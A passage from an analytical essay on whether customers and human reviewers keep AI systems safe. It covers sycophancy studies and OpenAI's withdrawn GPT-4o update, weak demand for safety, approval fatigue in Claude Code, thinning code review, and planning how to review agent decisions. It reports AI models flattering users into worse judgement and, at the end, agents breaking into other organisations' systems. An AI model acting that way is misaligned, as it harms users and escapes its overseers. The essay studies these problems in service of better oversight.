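To see whether human judges had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a preference dataset that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the labels:

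chance that the judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight. The formula correctly predicted 71% of choices in comparisons it had not been fitted to. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but judges also favoured truthful answers. No single feature raised or lowered a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

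RLHF can greatly amplify a preference that small. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and judges choose the flattering one 56% of the time. The reward model learns to score that answer higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If training then fully maximises the score minus β times the drift from the earlier model, it multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.24/β). A model that used to flatter users half the time would then do so 92% of the time with β at 0.1, or 62% with β at 0.5.

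Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier stages had probably contributed. They also showed people persuasive answers that agreed with a common misconception, alongside answers that corrected it and explained why. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These judges did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came from ignorance rather than a wish to be agreed with. Better-informed judges would make fewer of these mistakes, but users who rate their own chatbots may be influenced by flattery as well as ignorance.

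Agreement is often the right response, though, and counting it all as flattery exaggerates the problem. At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader assess both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set, the grader's decisions matched those of human experts about 93% of the time. They applied it to three preference datasets:

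| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference on false moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Contractors imagining that they had made the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on differing values | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

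In all the other comparisons, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that judges do not generally reward flattery, since much of their preference for agreement appears where the user is right. But Chatbot Arena voters, the group of the three most like ordinary customers, favoured agreement with false moral or personal claims by the widest margin. That figure may rest on little more than a hundred comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

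Replacing human judges with AI feedback does not necessarily solve this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one whose judge was instructed to play these values down. Personalisation had a larger effect, with a profile of the user placed just before the question raising inappropriate agreement by seven points on average across 14 models.

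### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, adding a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company believes that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

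OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. In such trials, the company typically measures ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of its tests before release tracked sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the trial users' approval, and it released the update.

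The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI corrected the fault within days for the sake of its own product, so optimists about the market can cite this episode as evidence. But the same kind of customers had liked the update in the trial, and a slightly less flattering version would have passed the same tests and might never have attracted complaints. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when trial users like the model.

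### Advice that people like

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how common flattery is in 11 models that developers have not withdrawn, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The paper's first version (2025) used a GPT-4o model from November 2024, before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew.

One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the writer in every case, but the models' verdicts favoured the writer 51% of the time. The models had only two verdicts to choose from, so random choice would have given about the same result, and the figure may reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. The models also approved of potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto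 a document, in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each participant a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

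The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made them trust it more but did not change how much flattery affected their judgement. In a separate analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

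In the live chats, participants rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because developers have little reason to remove a behaviour that attracts users.

This conclusion may well be right, but the experiments provide only limited support for it. The alternative to flattery was a chatbot that disapproved of the user whatever had happened, and people rated flattery only 9% above that. They might have preferred a chatbot that tactfully explained which part of the quarrel was their fault. The experiments included no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Each participant in the live experiment used only one chatbot, so nobody chose between the two.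 The researchers paid participants $4 each, and nobody spent their own money.

Some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Users protested again when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Money was at least involved, since access to the old model had become a subscription benefit. But the protesters may have valued the model's warmth or writing rather than its flattery, or simply disliked losing something familiar.

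Developers have an even stronger reason to please users of companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, describes a study that used INTIMA, a set of 368 prompts. The prompts test whether a model deepens a user's attachment, for example by agreeing when it should not, or limits it, for example by suggesting that the user talk to other people. The four models tested were general-purpose models rather than companion products, and they deepened attachment more often than they limited it. The balance differed between companies, which suggests that it depends partly on how they design their models.

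The other study examined more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion app. Its researchers found verbal abuse, harassment and encouragement of self-harm, among other problems, and found that some users went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust or rely on the chatbot. The excerpts came from an online community of Replika users, who probably share unusual conversations more often than ordinary ones. People who stay with a harmful companion could be rewarding the harm or tolerating it for the companionship. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the companion's behaviour and see who cancelled.

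### What businesses budget for

A travel company has less reason than a lonely user to want a chatbot that flatters, since it may have to deal with a customer who sued because the chatbot advised it. Business leaders report growing interest in "responsible AI", a broad term that includes privacy and fairness as well as safety. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, which did not cover China, the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025.

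Asked about the main obstacles, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, 48% budgets or other resources, 41% uncertainty about regulation and 38% technical limitations. Only 14% named a lack of support from executives. Money is a common problem, but more organisations lack people with the necessary knowledge, and they could not fix that immediately with a larger budget.

Companies' budgets for responsible AI are small relative to their revenue. Stanford HAI reports that 22% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $50 million or more on it. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, $50 million is 0.17% of revenue. Most organisations with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. Companies spend this money on specialists, lawyers and technical systems, which shows that they will pay to control the AI they use, but not that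 they will pay a developer more for a model that behaves better.

The same survey shows which problems they try to control:

| Risk | Organisations that consider it relevant | Organisations actively reducing it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Breaking regulations | 63% | 53% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions by the system | 44% | 29% |
| Loss of jobs | 16% | 11% |
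| Harm to national security | 12% | 6% |

Almost as many organisations work on inaccuracy as worry about it. About two-thirds as many work on unintended actions as worry about them, and half as many work on national security risks as worry about them. This is roughly what one would expect if buyers pay to protect themselves against their own losses and leave harm to outsiders for someone else to deal with. Unintended actions may also be harder to prevent than inaccurate answers, which could explain part of the gap.

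More encouragingly, 62% of respondents named security and risk as an obstacle to using AI agents at full scale, while 34% named budgets or other resources. If those fears are holding back purchases, a developer that removed them could sell far more agents. This is probably the survey's best evidence that safety work can pay for itself, although respondents did not have to back their answers with purchases.

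Buyers would also have to be able to tell which product is safer. According to Stanford HAI, nearly all frontier developers publish results on the same few capability tests, but very few do so on common tests of safety, security and fairness. Of seven leading models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of the nine such tests that Stanford HAI checked. Developers also run their own tests, but they rarely disclose the results in a form that lets buyers compare models. Buyers can't learn much from experience either, because only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025.

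### Certificates and prices

A buyer who cannot test a model can ask its supplier for a certificate instead. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, influenced responsible-AI decisions at 36% of the organisations in the survey, and the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, did so at 33%. Laws had more influence, with the European Union's privacy law affecting decisions at 60% and its AI Act at 43%.

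These figures cover how organisations run their own AI work, not how many would turn down a supplier without a certificate. A certificate for good management, like other checks on procedure, is also weak evidence about a particular model. And a powerful customer may want fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Many companies are more worried about what AI costs. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. One AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating", and added that some open models were as good. This is one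 executive's opinion and doesn't show how many companies have switched.

Even a reliable count would say little about safety. Suppose a travel company pays $500,000 a year for a model that is both more capable and safer than an alternative costing $50,000. Leaving aside the trouble of switching, it will stay with the expensive model only if

value of extra quality + value of extra safety > $450,000

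The company will stay if the two together are worth more than $450,000 to it and switch if they are worth less. Its decision won't show how much of that value comes from the extra safety, which could be worth nothing to it in either case.

The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that safety sells. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers, according to Ramp data cited by Axios. Those customers may have wanted a trustworthy supplier, but they may equally have wanted better help with programming. To separate these motives, a study would have to keep quality the same while changing safety and price. None of the surveys and experiments described above does this. Cheng and colleagues changed the chatbot's behaviour but charged nothing, while the business surveys asked about budgets and obstacles without offering a choice of products.

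### What people want as voters

Americans express much stronger views about AI when they are not being asked to buy it. In a national poll quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The same post quotes the political analyst David Shor, who reports that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that 80% think it will probably cause widespread job losses within ten years.

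It is less clear how much these opinions matter to the people who hold them. In Shor's data, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues by importance, roughly level with crime. Its importance had risen as much in the latest week as in the previous year, so the ranking may soon be out of date. Even Mowshowitz, who wants stronger action on AI risk, doubts that the polls would show as much hostility after accounting for how little most people follow the subject.

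Even so, people use AI heavily. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice. If young adults favour slowing AI as often as everyone else does, at least a quarter of them both want it slowed and have asked it for relationship advice.

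People can sincerely pay for AI and also support a rule to slow its development. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.6 billion a month. A subscriber who cancelled a $20 monthly plan would reduce that revenue by one part in 280 million, and she would lose a useful tool while her colleagues kept theirs. A rule that slowed every developer would have a real effect on the pace of development without putting her at a disadvantage. She may also be happy with the model she uses today and frightened of what might replace it in five years.

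A person can reasonably want the government to deal with a problem that her own purchases cannot solve, so high sales do not show that the public is content with how developers behave. Nor does a poll that finds support for slower development show that customers would pay extra for a more careful developer.

### A test with real purchases

A developer could test whether customers will pay for a safer model by selling two versions of the same one. Both would meet the same minimum safety standard, but one would have additional safety training and monitoring. Outside testers would confirm that the versions were equally accurate, fast and useful, and publish how often each failed. The developer would then offer both to every new customer and set the extra charge for the safer version at random.

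Suppose 80% of customers choose the safer version when it costs the same, 50% when it costs 10% more and 15% when it costs 30% more. For a developer with $10 billion of sales, spread evenly over its customers, the 10% surcharge would raise

0.10 × 0.50 × $10 billion = $500 million

The 30% surcharge would raise only $450 million because so few customers would accept it. If these were the only prices offered, customers would directly finance at most $500 million of this safety work a year. If 80% chose the safer version at no extra charge but almost nobody paid even 2% more, their preference for safety would be much like the preference for honest advice that people express in polls, where they don't have to pay for it.

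The developer should also sell versions that protect different people, because sales of a single "safer" version would not show which protection customers were paying for. One version might prevent the travel chatbot from inventing refund rules, which cost the travel company money. Another might prevent it from telling guests to cancel their payments to a hotel, which costs the hotelier money. If travel companies paid 10% more for the first version and nothing extra for the second, the optimists would be right that customers pay for reliability, but their critics would be right that customers don't pay to prevent harm to outsiders.

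For individual users, a study should compare a flattering chatbot with a candid but tactful one at several subscription prices. Renewals after six months would matter more than first-day ratings, because people may resent bad advice after acting on it, or may never connect the advice with its results.

The developer would need about 1,600 customers at each price to distinguish reliably between 50% and 55% take-up. Even Anthropic has far fewer very large customers than that, so the experiment would have to use smaller businesses, whose choices might differ from those of a bank or an airline. The developer would also have to promise in advance to publish the result, because a company that advertises its safety would be tempted to withhold a finding that nobody pays for safety.

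## Whether people do the overseeing when it is given to them

Funding human supervision pays for someone's time, but it doesn't guarantee that they check the work. Suppose the travel company has a clerk approve every refund its chatbot proposes. On her first morning, she opens each booking and compares it with the airline's rules. By the third week, after more than a thousand proposals without an error, she may be approving refunds without opening the bookings. Her wages are the same, and the company still records every refund as approved by a person.

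### Paid judges

By the middle of 2023, some people hired to write text were using ChatGPT to do it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They trained a program to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and ran it on 46 new ones from 44 workers. It classified between 33% and 46% of them as machine-made, depending on the threshold used.

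That July, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at researchers, and estimated that about a third of the summaries were written with a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, they asked some people not to use a language model and showed them the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Together, these measures cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers whose answers revealed that they had used a model, for instance by including stray text from ChatGPT's website, only 11 admitted it.

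The machine-made summaries kept more of the important keywords (40% against 31%), so a buyer who checked only for keywords would have preferred them. But they were also much more alike, which spoils data meant to record how people differ. A developer that bought preference data from workers who submit machine-made answers would pay the human price for AI feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated the price per judgment at 67 cents for a human and six cents for an AI.

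The share of participants who appear to use a language model varies greatly between marketplaces. In the summer of 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and recorded what people copied and pasted. It flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for using a language model, although every participant had an approval rating above 98% from earlier work. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged in the main surveys chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153.

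When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. A few people with many accounts may explain part of the problem, since 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the main survey had closely related internet addresses. The 8% on Prolific doesn't show that cheating has fallen since 2023, because the tasks and detection methods were different. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers said they had seen machine-generated ones.

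None of these studies looked at people who compare chatbot answers for a developer. But Mercor has caught some of its contractors using AI to rate AI. The way agencies treat contractors may not encourage loyalty. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of data labellers, then hired them back for a similar project at much lower pay.

Experts make mistakes too, for different reasons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote and other specialists reviewed. Epoch AI, which runs it, had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version appeared a month later, and its change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed,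 together 42% of the original 350.

A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who doesn't solve the problem again can easily miss a mistake. Nothing suggests that the mathematicians were lazy. Some of the corrections may also have been minor, and the collection may have changed since the second reviews. Still, the error rate estimated from the sample was about an eighth of the rate found later.

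### Users who approve an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who approve many of these requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it run without any approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, while people who had reached 750 sessions did it more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

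When Claude Code asks users for permission, they grant it 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone is weak evidence of careless oversight, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts. People can evidently say no when they have something worth reading, although they may reject a plan only because they have changed their minds about what they want.

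Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

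An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default setting, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a deleted database would have hurt nobody. They might have looked harder at a command that threatened their own company's files. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

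### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change to a company's code as a pull request, which a colleague can read before it takes effect. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, and gave them a year to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

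By the last month, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. In their main estimate, He and colleagues put AI's contribution lower, at 1.46 times, because the raw figure also reflects other changes at the company. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

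The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, this gives roughly the following:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
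| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers were therefore commenting on more code than before, but nine times as many changes were merged without a person looking at them. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention and approved the extra work without examining it closely.

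Some of this was the managers' decision rather than a lapse by reviewers. The company expanded AI review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and late in the period it approved some changes automatically. When people did review AI-written code, they seem to have done so carefully. These changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same programmer, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion.

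The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were not unusually likely to submit fixes in the two weeks after their AI-written code was added. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and that one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects is an unusually favourable case. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect on output is uncertain.

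A less comfortable explanation for the steady figures is that the old reviews had not been catching much. In that case the company lost little protection when it cut them. But programmers also learn how their colleagues' code works by reviewing it, and the company may notice the loss of that knowledge only when something breaks and nobody understands it.

### Why attention fades

Careful checking rarely finds a fault when almost everything is in order. If each check takes five minutes, the refund clerk can check 96 proposals in an eight-hour day. If one in 2,000 is wrong, she will find about one fault a month, and every other check will turn out to have been unnecessary. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this pattern, though those who had already handled 50 requests may also have been the fastest and least careful workers.

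Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, or to prefer it to one's own judgment. It can be quite sensible from the reviewer's point of view. Suppose the chatbot is right about 99% of refunds and the clerk, working independently, is right about 90%. In 1,000 cases, they disagree 108 times:

- in 99 cases the chatbot is right and the clerk is wrong
- in 9 cases the clerk is right and the chatbot is wrong

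Most people would stop arguing with a chatbot after losing eleven arguments out of twelve. But the company hired the clerk to catch the chatbot's mistakes, and her own judgment would have caught nine of the ten it made. The company can keep that benefit by having someone else review the disagreements, instead of asking the clerk to overrule the chatbot or give in. Hiding the chatbot's answer until she has reached her own would also help, since people in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment relied too much on a verdict they could see.

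Pay can also discourage careful review. A clerk who earns $2 per decision makes $24 an hour if she takes five minutes over each and $240 if she takes 30 seconds. Unless someone discovers the faults she misses, being careful costs her nine-tenths of what she could earn. A salary removes that incentive to rush but may leave a weaker one. At the company He and colleagues studied, the target was measured in completed pull requests per engineer, so an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to the reviewer's own number.

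Money may not be the only reason people use language models to answer surveys. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, respondents flagged for using one took longer than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference could be due to chance. They may have been saving effort rather than time, or filling in several surveys at once.

### Reviewing 30,000 agents

Even perfectly attentive reviewers would need to be very numerous. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, and each of them raises one decision an hour that takes a person five minutes. The number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is

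30,000 × 5/60 = 2,500

That allows no breaks. If the agents work around the clock and each reviewer manages six hours of reviewing in a shift, the company needs 10,000 people every day, and about 14,000 on the payroll to give everyone two days off a week.

The obvious economy is to review fewer decisions. Suppose one decision in 10,000 would do serious harm, which makes 72 a day. The company could review one decision in 20 at random. It could also have a program pick out the riskiest 2%. The table assumes that 90% of the harmful decisions fall within that 2%, close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic check blocked:

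| What people review | Decisions an hour | People reviewing at once | Harmful decisions a day that reach a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 30,000 | 2,500 | 72 |
| One in 20, at random | 1,500 | 125 | 3.6 |
| The riskiest 2% | 600 | 50 | 65 |
| The riskiest 2%, and one in 100 of the rest | 894 | 75 | 65 |

Reviewing a random 5% of decisions lets through 95% of the harm. Sorting decisions by risk does far better on these numbers. It may also help reviewers stay vigilant, because one in 222 of the decisions they see would be harmful instead of one in 10,000.

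Reviewers can miss harmful decisions that they see. If 2,500 people reviewed every decision and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would stop about ten a day. The 50 people reviewing the sorted queue would stop as many if they caught just over 15% of the harmful decisions in it.

The program can label harmful decisions as routine. A travel company would naturally rank refunds by size, so a person would review a $5,000 refund but not a message telling a guest to cancel a $300 payment to a hotel, even if the chatbot sent 10,000 of them. The seven harmful decisions the program misses each day are likely to be of a few kinds, which no reviewer will see unless the company also samples from the low-risk pile.

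The last row of the table includes such a sample. With it, a company would find one missed harmful decision about every two weeks, by which time the agents would have made about 100 such decisions. If the company raised the sample to one in ten, it would find one every day or two but would need another 220 reviewers.

### When the law requires a person

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a human to make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this can make matters worse. Lawmakers treat human oversight as the safeguard that justifies an agency's use of the algorithm, but hardly anyone has examined whether people can provide it. If they can't, the requirement reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its faults.

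A welfare office might want to detect fraud with software that wrongly accuses one claimant in ten. Legislators might well refuse to allow it, but they may agree if the office promises that a caseworker will check every accusation. If she then confirms 97% of them, nearly as many innocent people lose their benefits as would without her, and she can be blamed for the mistakes. Green would require the institution to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence beforehand that the proposed oversight works.

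Green objects to counting the caseworker as protection before anyone has tested how much she protects. The argument doesn't imply that removing her would be an improvement, since she may stop some of the worst errors and she gives claimants somebody to appeal to.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes some account of this problem. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and would probably not cover the travel chatbot. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the article says they should remain aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

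Article 14 is better than a bare demand for human approval, and it doesn't make anyone approve every action. But it mostly concerns what overseers can do. It sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch, and being told about automation bias is a weak defence against it. A recruiter could have an override button and a training certificate, but also have 400 applications to confirm in a morning. Her employer could cite all of this as evidence of oversight, but Green would still want to know how many of the software's mistakes she had caught.

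The obligation has not taken effect yet. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

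### Approving less and supervising better

Anthropic draws a more hopeful conclusion from its figures on experienced users. In its view, good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and people who approve less but interrupt more have moved from signing off each step to watching the work. Anthropic therefore advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action. This advice is in Anthropic's interest because it sells the agents, but its testers' performance also supports the advice.

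The agent also returns some decisions to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, because an agent that is confidently wrong or hiding something won't stop to ask.

The reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. Stopping something dangerous is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists, although some of the corrections may have been made for that purpose. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that software is easier to supervise than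 most work because people can test it before they release it.

People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to have some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

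Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share held among the 30,000 decisions an hour, a company could require human approval for all 240 irreversible ones, using 20 reviewers at a time, and let people watch the rest and interrupt when needed.

An interruption rate cannot show whether anyone is supervising well. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns, ten of them harmful, and two users each interrupt 90 times. One interrupts whenever she gets bored, so she will probably stop about one of the ten harmful turns. The other reads what the agent is doing and stops nine. Both have an interruption rate of 9%. Telling them apart requires comparing how often each interrupts harmful turns with how often each interrupts harmless ones.

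To measure this, a developer could repeat Anthropic's planted-command test on experienced users doing their own work, with their consent and with commands that only look dangerous. It would randomly assign users either to approve each action or to let the agent run and interrupt it when they choose. It would then count how many planted commands each group stopped in time and how many harmless ones it stopped by mistake. If the users free to interrupt stopped 40% of the planted commands and the approvers stopped 14%, Anthropic would be right that less approval can mean better supervision. If the users free to interrupt stopped only about 9%, roughly their usual interruption rate, they would not be supervising in any useful sense. A thousand users in each group would be enough to distinguish 14% from 20%.

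Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into their X-ray pictures. To test a reviewer's normal alertness, planted faults must be rare, because she will be more alert if she expects one every hour. A company that wants alert reviewers could instead plant faults often and pay a bonus for each one found. This would also give the refund clerk a reason to open the bookings.

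A software company could also plant faults in pull requests and compare how many get past an approval without comments, a review with comments and an automatic check. For a year or more after code is merged, it should also trace serious failures back to how the faulty code was approved. If approvals without comments caught no more faults than the automatic check alone, the company could stop asking for them and give its reviewers fewer changes to read carefully.

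## What outside pressure has changed so far

Supporters of outside pressure expect developers to do more safety work when others impose consequences for neglecting it. Until 2026 there was little evidence either way, because developers mostly wrote their own rules and faced few consequences for changing them. Then a series of security failures led to public criticism, government inquiries and protests by staff, and two leading developers slowed down. These pressures all came within a few months, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

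### Promises that developers could change

Developers' voluntary promises have a poor record. OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, as Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, the policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

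In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical limits with vaguer ones. In response, SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's rating from "moderate" to "weak". The version of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI, a research group, largely agreed and pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguards. But it warned that the many companies that had copied the policy might now loosen theirs too.

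OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has had an escape clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully. Each company has a sensible reason for wanting such a clause, but if every developer has one, a single careless developer can lead all the others to lower their standards.

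Dropping a promise doesn't necessarily make a company less careful. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week in February 2025, while the pledge was still in force, to check whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The company's longest announced training delay came nine months after it dropped the pledge.

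### What OpenAI changed

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' real computer systems without permission, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the best-known victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

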